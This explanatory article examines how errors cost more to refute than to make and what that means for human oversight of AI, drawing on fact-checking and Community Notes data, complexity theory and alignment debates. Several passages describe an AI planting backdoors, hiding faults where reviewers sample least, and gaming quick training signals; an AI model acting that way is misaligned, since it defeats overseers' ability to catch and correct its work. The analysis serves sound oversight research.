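# The cost gap between making and refuting errors as a limit on human oversight of AI

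## Making errors, refuting them, and overseeing AI

The cost gap between making and refuting errors is the difference between the effort needed to produce a false claim or faulty piece of work and the effort needed to show that it is wrong. Writers on politics complained about this gap long before computers. It now matters for AI safety because AI systems produce code, proofs and reports faster than people can read them, and overseeing these systems usually depends on a person noticing errors in their output. If errors take far more effort to refute than to make, people could have less control over AI systems as output grows.

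### Brandolini's adage

The best-known statement of the gap comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it, or about ten times as much. This became known as Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. Brandolini had been reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book about judgment, and had then watched Silvio Berlusconi, the former prime minister, face the journalist Marco Travaglio on an Italian talk show. Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist, made a similar complaint in 1845. He said his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed a long, dry dissertation to show what it left out.

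Brandolini's adage is an observation that he did not test or measure. Itamar makes the same point in the newsletter *Brandolini's Law* and prefers a weaker version, that nonsense often takes more energy to refute than to create. Individual cases vary widely. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes, which is nearly 100 times as long, counting eight-hour days. Mathematicians, by contrast, can refute an obviously wrong proof of a famous problem in far less time than its inventor spent on it. The stories that circulate probably overrepresent errors that take a long time to refute, since people only bother to refute nonsense that has already convinced somebody.

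### An invented citation

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources, and the reply includes a journal article that does not exist. The chatbot is the *generator*, meaning whoever or whatever produces the work being checked. The *overseer* is the person who decides, alone or with tools, whether to accept that work. This could be the student or a librarian the student asks for help. Inventing the reference takes almost no work. The chatbot's language model predicts patterns in text, and references follow a very regular pattern, so it can produce an author, title, journal and page numbers in the right form within seconds.

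Disproving an invented reference takes longer than making one up. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) studied invented references in papers from computational linguistics conferences. Its checkers followed whatever the reference offered, such as a link, an identifier or a venue, and searched the web for the title when they had too little to go on. They declared a reference invented only if no such paper turned up, or if the nearest match differed in at least two key details. The search ends when the checker finds the paper, so it has no natural stopping point if the paper doesn't exist. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, concedes in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that nobody can prove definitively that a reference is invented. A librarian can say where a real article ought to be, and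 that it isn't there.

Invented unpublished documents are harder to refute, because no index lists all the real ones. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT now generates 15 percent of the library's emailed reference questions. The library expects to limit the time its staff spend on verification, which is sensible given their fixed hours but means that some invented records will go unrefuted.

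In oversight, *refutation* means showing a judge that a claim or piece of work is wrong. Suspicion alone is not enough. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in AI survey papers were fake. When the researchers checked the source files of 50 surveys, they found a rate of about 0.14%. The original figure came from errors in how they had extracted and classified the references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which looked for invented references in computing education research, counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and it contained demonstrably false bibliographic details. Such a strict standard protects innocent authors, but it is also one reason refutation takes so much work.

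In the student's case, the *cost gap* is the difference between a few seconds of computing and, say, 15 minutes of a librarian's time. Brandolini spoke of a ratio, but the absolute amount matters more to an overseer. A claim that takes one second to write and ten to refute has a tenfold ratio but burdens hardly anybody. Spending 15 minutes on each reference is a burden when there are hundreds, and each check still takes 15 minutes however cheap the generator becomes.

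### How people oversee AI

People oversee AI systems during training and after release. In training, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare or score outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This need not take many ratings. Jan Leike writes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay on OpenAI's safety research, that training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have labelled every episode by hand.

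After release, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. With AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, the person may have to decide whether to let the system act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approved 97% of its requests to take a particular step but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. Most of the steps were probably safe, so the 97% doesn't measure how often users missed errors, though Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. In August 2026, the company replaced step-by-step human approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans.

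Oversight of either sort works only if the overseer can tell good work from bad with a reasonable amount of time and effort. Length alone can make this take too long. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked five people questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader should manage such questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the researchers allowed only five. Without help, four of the five participants answered only 49% correctly on average (the fifth scored 89%, and the researchers left that person out of the results). The four were able to understand the stories but ran out of time.

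Expert work presents a different difficulty, which more time may not solve. People can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on the use of AI in university mathematics, gives the example of a proof step that may be valid or may only look valid. To tell which, a checker needs essentially the same competence as someone writing the proof.

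The number of AI actions to check also limits human oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, expects that even if researchers find a way to judge any single action of a very powerful model, the method will cost too much to apply to every action in training, let alone in use. Software is already close to that point. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic code reviewer that OpenAI built because there is too much AI-written code for humans to review thoroughly. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. No comparable supply of human reviewers exists, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains by arguing that AI labour scales like an industrial process while human oversight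 does not.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that they could not check unaided, or lack the resources to check in full. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner would like to train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The training therefore has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can score well on that signal by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes using thorough inspections sparingly and quick signals the rest of the time, while learning when the quick signals can be trusted.

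Later definitions put more weight on ability. Bowman and colleagues define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) asks whether a limited overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system with far fewer resources. But an overseer can fail long before the AI system becomes superhuman. A competent person could judge much of what such systems produce after enough study, but nobody has the resources for that much study. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz states the aim for software: people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

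### Whether checking costs more or less than producing

Much work on AI oversight starts from the opposite premise to Brandolini's adage, which would be grounds for pessimism if taken literally. "Evaluation is easier than generation" is one of Leike's main reasons for optimism, and his best example comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews at three hours each take 12. When separate committees judged the same submissions in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by chance, and they can also make the same mistake. Even so, the reviews provided a usable signal with about one hour of checking for every 80 hours of writing.

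The same conference also provides an example for the other side. After NeurIPS 2025, the company GPTZero audited all 4,841 accepted papers and found fabricated citations in 53 of them, as *HALLMARK* (2026) recounts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 such citations, in papers that had each passed three to five expert reviewers. The reviewers were hardly careless, since their job is to assess methods, novelty and results, and the 12 hours do not cover confirming that every cited source exists. The episode is therefore poor evidence that invented citations are hard to spot, because few people were looking for them. It does show that reviewers can judge a whole paper in little time while some of its claims remain unchecked.

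Both premises can therefore be true, but of different tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei arranges tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and here Wei quotes Brandolini. At the far end is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test for benefits to the general population. Leike also admits exceptions, such as a signature, which is easier for its owner to write than for a stranger to authenticate. Where a task falls in this range depends largely on how much a checker must examine to find an error. AI systems do tasks from across the range, and a single piece of work often combines them.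 For example, a program may pass its tests in seconds and still contain a security hole that takes days to find.

### Honest mistakes and errors made to pass inspection

An honest mistake is one that nothing has shaped to escape notice. If a model miscopies a date, for example, the wrong date is as likely to be where the overseer looks as anywhere else. Other errors are shaped by the inspection itself, in ways that help them get past it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that AI-written code may introduce severe bugs by accident or on purpose, and the possibility of deliberate bugs changes how much work checking takes.

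Leike imagines an AI system that writes code for training other models and, by controlling only the source of randomness, plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that its maker can later trigger. A human reviewer who has never heard of the trick reads the code and sees nothing wrong. A reviewer who fears sabotage also can't use the easiest test, running the program to see what happens, because that might do the damage. Leike grants that under these conditions rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. This is a large concession, because his optimism rests partly on evaluation being easier than production, but he thinks even hostile work might still take less effort to evaluate than to produce.

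Errors can become adapted to the people who check them without any plan to deceive. If raters consistently overlook some kind of fault, training on their ratings will not remove it, and will encourage it wherever faulty answers read better than sound ones. Invented citations partly illustrate this. The citations still judged fabricated after the recount in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* combined parts of real references into publications that do not exist, and so passed the checks that readers and simple tools apply. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and a hurried reader will accept a plausible reference. Measurements on ordinary slips may therefore understate how much work it takes to refute errors that have been selected, deliberately or not, for getting past checks.

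How badly does the cost gap damage human oversight once AI systems produce more than people can check? Which designs narrow the gap: debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first before a weaker judge; answers that come with an easy way to check them; or AI help for the people checking?

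## Why refuting an error can cost more than making it

Refuting an error can take five kinds of work. Somebody has to notice that something may be wrong, locate the fault, demonstrate that it is one, persuade whoever decides, and undo what people have built on the error. The effort each takes can differ enormously, even for a single error. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which one of Kempe's steps fails. Other mathematicians could then check the map for themselves, so nearly all the effort had gone into noticing and locating the flaw. Undoing the error also took little work, since Heawood used what remained of the argument to prove that five colours are enough.

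### Which costs the generator can raise

A polished answer takes a language model no more computation than a clumsy one, so readers who rely on clumsy writing to warn them of errors get no warning. Some faults also do harm long before anyone identifies them as the cause. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an everyday example in the discussion of his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He bends his neck without thinking to see a badly placed screen, feels sore only later, and then has to work out why.

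Faults take longer to find in longer work, and an AI system can easily produce long work. The system only partly controls how hard a fault is to demonstrate once someone finds it. If a program has a security hole, whoever finds it can prove it by breaking in, however tidy the code looks. But the system can also make claims that no such test can settle, or word a claim so loosely that no single fact contradicts it.

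Persuading the judge takes more work if the generator can reply, because it can produce a fluent answer to every objection and the judge has to assess each one. How much this matters depends on the judge, since rhetoric may well sway a tired manager but has no effect on a computer that checks a proof.

The effort needed to undo an error depends mainly on how long it stood and how much people built on it. A fast generator increases this effort because people can build on a lot of its work before anyone checks it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and help make the safety case for each new generation of agents, which then takes over more of the research. They argue that this work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages it, because much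 of the research has no clear criteria for success and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. An error in an early assessment could then lead people to hand later research to agents they should not have trusted.

### Certificates, NP and coNP

Some answers come with a *certificate*, extra material that lets a checker confirm them with little effort. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can check them in a split second. Cook argues that an unreliable AI system can still be useful on such tasks because wrong answers are easy to discard.

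Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes this idea precise for yes-or-no questions. A type of question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a certificate, that is quick to check. Suppose the question is whether some of the numbers 14, 27, 33, 51, 68 and 92 add up to 111. The answer is yes, and the certificate is 27, 33 and 51, which takes two additions to check.

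If the target is 100, the answer is no, and that has no obvious short proof. A checker could try all 64 ways of choosing from six numbers, but 60 numbers can be chosen from in about 10^18 ways. Cleverer methods skip many of these, though nobody has found one that stays fast for every long list of large numbers.

In the class *coNP*, by contrast, every "no" answer has a short certificate. A typical question in coNP asks whether a rule holds in every case. For example, the rule "either A and B are both true, or A is false" does not, and the certificate is the case where A is true and B is false. If a rule with 50 letters does hold in every case, the obvious way to confirm it is to try about 10^15 combinations.

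Let x be the question, w a possible certificate of limited length, and V a checking procedure that outputs 1 if w passes. V's running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

- For a question in NP, the answer is "yes" exactly when ∃w V(x, w) = 1, meaning that at least one w passes.
- For a question in coNP, the answer is "yes" exactly when ∀w V(x, w) = 1, meaning that every w passes.

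One example is enough to establish a "there exists" claim or refute an "every" claim. Refuting a "there exists" claim or establishing an "every" claim requires ruling out every possible example.

Nobody has proved that these differences in effort are unavoidable. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find. This is hard to prove, partly because a proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Another open conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, is more relevant to refutation because it implies that some questions have short certificates for "yes" but not for "no". It is at least as hard to prove, since a proof of it would also prove P ≠ NP.

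The same logic applies to claims about evidence. Someone who says "a study found X" can support the claim by naming the study, which a reader may need five minutes to look up. If the claim is false, refuting it means showing that no study found X. If 2,000 papers might be relevant and each takes five minutes to skim, checking them all takes about 167 hours, and a study outside the list might still exist. The claim "no study found X" takes just as much work to establish when it is true, but when it is false, anyone who knows of one such study can refute it. It therefore takes more work to refute an AI system that invents evidence than one that wrongly denies that evidence exists.

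Vague errors take even more work to refute. A librarian can check an exact reference by looking in one journal issue, but checking "studies have found X" could mean searching the whole literature.

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, so they fit such searches only loosely. The time needed to skim papers grows only in proportion to their number, which a complexity theorist would call easy, but an overseer with one free hour still can't do 167 hours of reading.

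### Wentworth's argument and the replies

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P ≠ NP does not show that checking work is generally easier than doing it, though people sometimes take it that way. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture implies only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

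His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Generating one is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But verifying that a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters objected that the two tasks are not comparable, because the generator has to write only one program of its own choosing, while the verifier has to handle every possible program. Many programs are also easy to verify, such as those with no loops and no functions that call themselves, which always halt. Another commenter offered a better example, the semiprime, which is a product of two primes. Anyone can make a large semiprime by multiplying two primes, but verifying that a large number is semiprime is very hard without its factors. If the maker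 provides the two primes as a certificate, verification becomes easy. Which task is harder can therefore depend on whether the overseer may demand a certificate.

The most developed reply came from a commenter who defended delegating work to AI, a position that Wentworth's later essay attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. The commenter argued that an overseer can reject whatever is hard to verify and ask again. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. Likewise, an overseer who wants a program that halts can refuse one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic.

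Many websites already use a version of this strategy, as another commenter pointed out. They have users write in a simpler notation instead of HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless.

Rejecting work that is hard to check avoids the problem in the halting example, but the overseer loses any sound work in that category, and some tasks may have no version that is easy to check. The overseer must also recognise which work is hard to check. Wentworth's side of the discussion answered that an adversary would look for cases that fool the overseer as well as the checking procedure. A malicious program might look as if it obviously halts, so the overseer would have no reason to reject it.

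The two sides then disagreed about how many errors a checker has to catch. Wentworth's side argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one were punishable by death, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. The defender of delegation replied that on those terms nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability of being caught". This seems right for fraud and much routine work, where one missed error does limited damage and the risk of getting caught can deter cheating. The argument is weak where a single missed error would be disastrous. It also applies less to honest mistakes, because penalties don't deter them, although catching some of them helps developers improve the system.

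A more important reply for oversight was that finding a flaw is a different task from checking a reported one. The same commenter conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but said that a correct report of one is usually easy to verify. As evidence, the commenter cited a contest for C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave, and judged that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. An AI system could then search for flaws while a person verifies what it finds.

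Wentworth's side objected that people would mostly miss counterexamples even if they were common, so a lack of known cases proves little. They also cited juries, whose unreliability might mean that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a flaw in another's case. This is weak evidence because, as another commenter noted, jurors may also err when courts explain the criteria badly or when jurors ignore them.

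The defender of delegation answered the point about unnoticed counterexamples by suggesting a search for flaws that take one, ten or 100 hours to recognise. This is a good answer for software, where people can also settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. It helps less with arguments and long-range forecasts, where there is no quick test and even an opposing AI system may be unable to find the flaw with reasonable effort.

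One reader raised a problem that these replies do not solve. An overseer can fix every flaw that an AI system reports and still not know whether any remain. The overseer ultimately needs a reason to believe that the code does exactly what they want, which is an "every" claim.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his argument to ordinary goods. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Critics replied that checking whether a chair is comfortable is still easier than making a comfortable chair. They also objected that he was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when the original claim was only that it is easier than generation.

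The critics are right about the original claim, but an overseer can still run out of time checking work that would have taken even longer to produce. Wentworth's stronger argument in reply is that if people's survival depends on an AI system having some hard-to-verify property, they can't safely delegate the system's alignment, however easy everything else is to check. Whether any such property exists, and how hard it would be to verify with AI help, is still disputed.

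### Hiding a fault in one place

The defender of delegation attributed most cases of difficult verification to what they called the "position of the interior". An attacker can concentrate on hiding a fault in one place, while a defender has to spread their effort over every place it might be. In *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir (2026) makes the same point about bugs, and argues that an attacker can show a bug exists with one example, whereas a defender has to establish that all the bugs are gone, which nobody can check. The claim that nobody can check this is slightly too strong, since formal proofs can rule out whole classes of bug in some programs, but it describes ordinary code review well.

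A generator can write one bad line in a 1,000-line program in a moment. A reviewer who needs a minute to read each line would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, to read the whole program. If they recognise the bad line as soon as they reach it, they will find it after about 500 lines on average, but they would have to read all 1,000 lines to establish that a program has no bad line.

Now suppose the reviewer has time to read only 100 of the 1,000 lines. If they always read the lines that look most sensitive, such as those that handle passwords, a generator that has learned this habit can put the fault among the other 900. If they choose 100 lines at random, they have a 10% chance of reading the bad line, wherever it is. No other way of choosing 100 lines does better against a generator that places the fault at random. In general, a reviewer who reads k of n lines at random has a k/n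 chance of reading the bad line, so doubling the length of the program halves the chance for the same effort.

A reviewer can also miss the error even after reading the bad line. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that a checker who examines something faulty notices the fault. The chance of catching the bad line is then d × k/n. With a detection rate of 80%, the reviewer who reads 100 lines has an 8% chance of catching it.

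The generator can also lower the detection rate by choosing where to put a fault. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer catches 90% of faults in 950 simple lines and 30% of faults in 50 intricate ones. An accidental fault is equally likely to be on any line, so a reviewer who reads everything catches it 87% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3). If the generator puts the fault in an intricate line, the same reviewer catches it 30% of the time. Reading the 50 intricate lines four more times would take 200 minutes and raise the 30% to 83% if each reading were independent. In practice, a reviewer who has missed a fault once will probably tend to miss it again.

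Some faults are even harder to find. Two lines of code that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and 1,000 lines make 499,500 pairs, although a competent reader can dismiss most of them. Running the program may not reveal the fault either. If the bad line takes effect only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a computer testing a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try every possible value.

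Telling the reviewer where the error is saves most of this time. If an assistant flags line 637 and the reviewer needs ten minutes to confirm the fault, the check takes ten minutes instead of up to 17 hours. But a false alarm also takes ten minutes to dismiss, so 100 false alarms take as long as reading the whole program.

The attacker's advantage is also limited when the attacker is an AI system under oversight. An outside hacker who fails can often try again, but overseers who catch an AI system planting a fault can withdraw the system and recheck its earlier work. A system that plants many faults therefore has to hide all of them.

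### Features that make refutation cheap or expensive

Overseers can often tell in advance whether errors in a task will take a lot of effort to refute. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) says that checking whether code passes a specific test takes little effort, while it takes much more to check whether the code fulfils its specification, whether a human-written proof is sound, or whether an academic paper is any good. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction within alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that a great deal of such work would help them automate conceptual research safely.

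Refuting an error can also take a long time. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay listed inventions that had seemed promising, including supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Their problems emerged only after people had built and sold them, sometimes decades later.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to become much better at tasks that are easy to verify than at other tasks. If Wei is right, overseers should be wary of treating a system's record on easily checked work as a reason to trust it on work that is hard to check.

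| Feature of the task | Refutation is cheap if | Refutation is expensive if | Main cost affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the false claim | it is an "every" or "none" claim, and someone knows a counterexample | it is a "there exists" claim with many places to search | Demonstrating |
| Supporting material | the generator has to supply a certificate or an exact reference | the generator may leave its claim vague or unsupported | Locating, demonstrating |
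| Size and structure | the work is short and its parts are separate | the work is long and faults can lie in combinations of parts | Locating |
| Origin of the fault | the fault is accidental | the generator chose where to hide it | Noticing, locating |
| Test of success | an experiment, a formal check or an actual attack can settle the matter | people have to rely on judgment without clear criteria | Demonstrating, persuading |
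| Time until the fault shows | the work fails at once | harm appears years later | Noticing, undoing |
| Later use | nobody has built on the work yet | other work already depends on it | Undoing |

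## What refuting errors costs in practice

Measuring Brandolini's ratio would require timing both the making and the refuting of the same error. Jeff Yates's check of the COVID-19 video provides one such pair of times, but an extreme one. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of the network's members, covers money and staff. The public records of Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, contain timestamps and ratings. Neither of these large datasets records the hours people spent making or refuting an error.

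The data bear on the work needed to refute one error, the delay between an error's appearance and its refutation, and coverage, which is the share of outputs that a person checks. These can vary independently. A fact-checker might need only an hour to refute a claim, but start four days after it appears and never check a thousand other claims made that week.

### Professional fact-checking

Professional fact-checkers do much of their work before they gather evidence. They find claims, choose which to check based on public interest, urgency, possible harm and whether the claim can be verified, and look for earlier checks of the same claim. They then collect evidence, which can include transcribing recordings, and write up the result. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who already use AI for several of these steps. Members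 of the International Fact-Checking Network must also document each check well enough for others to repeat it, which adds work, but readers who don't trust the checker need that documentation.

The network's survey shows how small the organisations are, though it doesn't report hours or cost per check. Of the 141 organisations that replied, 74.5% had budgets under $500,000 in 2025, and 14.2% had less than $20,000. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. More than a third cut staff during the year, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

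The *2026 census* from the Duke Reporters' Lab, which counts fact-checking projects each year, lists 10 that started in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped (Ryan, 2026). The total fell only slightly, from 464 to 441, and is still more than double the 2016 figure. The closures seem to have more to do with funding than with how hard claims are to refute. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States in early 2025, and other funders cut back too.

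Ryan's census of the previous year allows a rough estimate of output. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, which helps search engines find them. About 38,000 articles carried the tag in the first five months of 2025, when there were 443 active projects, so the average project published about four a week. This rate can't be converted into hours per check, because some projects don't use the tag and many have other work, such as teaching media literacy.

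Besides taking time, refuting errors can put fact-checkers at legal and personal risk. In the network's survey, 20% of organisations faced lawsuits in 2025 and 65% faced harassment or threats. Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over her reporting on a 1982 airport bombing.

Professional checks are also slow to appear. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median check came out four days after the false story first appeared. Checking may have taken only a small part of that time, with the story unnoticed or waiting behind other claims for the rest.

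### How a Community Note reaches a verdict

On X, volunteer contributors write short notes that correct posts or add missing context, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Most other notes stay in a category called "needs more ratings", where only contributors can see them.

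Laprevotte sets out the core of the scoring method. It predicts the rating that contributor u will give note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generously the contributor tends to rate. f_u is the contributor's position on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. If a note appeals to only one side, the product f_u × f_n accounts for most of its support. The remainder, i_n, is the note's own score. To appear in public, a note needs a score of at least 0.40, an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and enough ratings to meet some further conditions.

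The method also pulls scores towards zero, as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If k people have rated a note, and r is their average support after adjusting for their generosity and viewpoints, the note's score is r × k/(k + 9). With ten ratings, a note needs an average of 0.76 to reach 0.40, but with 50 ratings it needs only 0.47. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note to 0.40, but it also lowers the scores of good notes that few people rate.

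Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every condition of the core method except the score. About a third of them would eventually have passed if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. But few were likely to get further ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 69% received no more from qualified contributors after the third day. X has since added a second scoring method that can accept notes with fewer ratings.

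### Fast objections and slow verdicts

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, measured the delays for 30,791 English-language notes on health posts. The median delay was 10.4 hours from a post to its first note, and 7.2 hours from that note to a verdict of helpful or not helpful. A tenth of first notes took more than 49 hours, and a tenth of verdicts took more than 76. 87.9% of the notes never got a verdict, so the verdict times cover only the remaining 12.1%.

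The results are similar across all topics. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.6 million notes from the system's first four years. X showed 8.3% of them, after an average delay of 26 hours. A post can have several proposed notes, so the share of posts is more informative. Only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever had one shown. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot received 90 proposed notes, none of which X had shown publicly by the time of the study. The paper also cites earlier research that found an average delay of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

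These percentages include notes that are wrong and notes that argue only that the post needs no note, so they don't measure how often a correct refutation fails. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a closer measure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never reached the public. The fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed likewise thought the system worked worst on contested subjects, where opponents rarely agree on a note.

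Replies disputing a misleading post on X usually appear long before its first Community Note. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that had received notes, looking for ones that disputed the post with a specific reason or evidence. Within two hours, 99.3% of the posts had at least one. The median time to the first such reply was six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note.

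The 99.3% is less impressive than it looks, because 79% of posts in a comparison group with no notes and no requests for one also drew such a reply within two hours, as did 88% of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The noted posts averaged more than 1,200 replies each, so even a low rate of misclassification would produce a "fact-check" under nearly all of them. The researchers also counted attempted corrections regardless of accuracy. The groups differ more in the number of such replies. By the time a first note typically arrived, noted posts had an average of 70, compared with 13 for posts whose proposed notes never appeared and nine for posts with no notes or requests.

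On X, people noticed many of these errors within minutes and often gave a reason or evidence, but a verdict that both sides accepted took hours or never came. Accepted verdicts are therefore much scarcer than objections, and readers who find 70 objections under a post still have to work out which to believe. Whether accepted verdicts change what readers believe is a separate question.

### What AI note writers changed

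X announced in mid-2025 that AI systems could write Community Notes, and admitted the first one that September. Human contributors still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the daily number of notes shown had risen by 86% a year later. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed. Outside counts also show fast growth. In an early count in Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of visible notes, and in a 2026 count by the publication Indicator, eight bots wrote 50%.

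AI writers probably don't account for the whole 86%, because X introduced its more lenient second scoring method during the same year. But they do seem to have extended the system's reach, since 42% of posts with a publicly shown note in June 2026 had no human-written note, even an unsuccessful one.

AI has also made drafting very fast. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts a health note in under two minutes on average. They compare this with the hours before a human note appears, but most of that time is delay, during which perhaps nobody is writing. An AI writer on X has to wait too, because it can only write about posts that users have already questioned in some way. The median post was about three hours old when it reached the broadest list of such posts, and ten hours old when it reached the narrowest, which requires the strongest demand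 from users.

Better drafts don't guarantee faster acceptance. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing contributors all rated the AI notes more favourably, but X showed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. Where a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

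De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found the opposite order in the first months of 2026, when X showed 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. The two results are compatible because Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, whereas De and colleagues compared all notes, and AI writers can choose posts where a note is likely to succeed. By Laprevotte's count, contributors and AI systems wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published only 91,670 of them, or 10.7%.

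Ratings give a rough idea of how much human attention it takes to get a note shown. In the data of De and colleagues, an average of 76 people rated each human-written note and 33 rated each AI-written one. Dividing these averages by the share of each kind of note that X showed publicly gives about 840 ratings for each human-written note shown and about 235 for each AI-written one. The June 2026 figures from Miller and colleagues show a similar gap. Their AI writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of the notes shown, so the remaining notes took nearly four times as many ratings per note shown.

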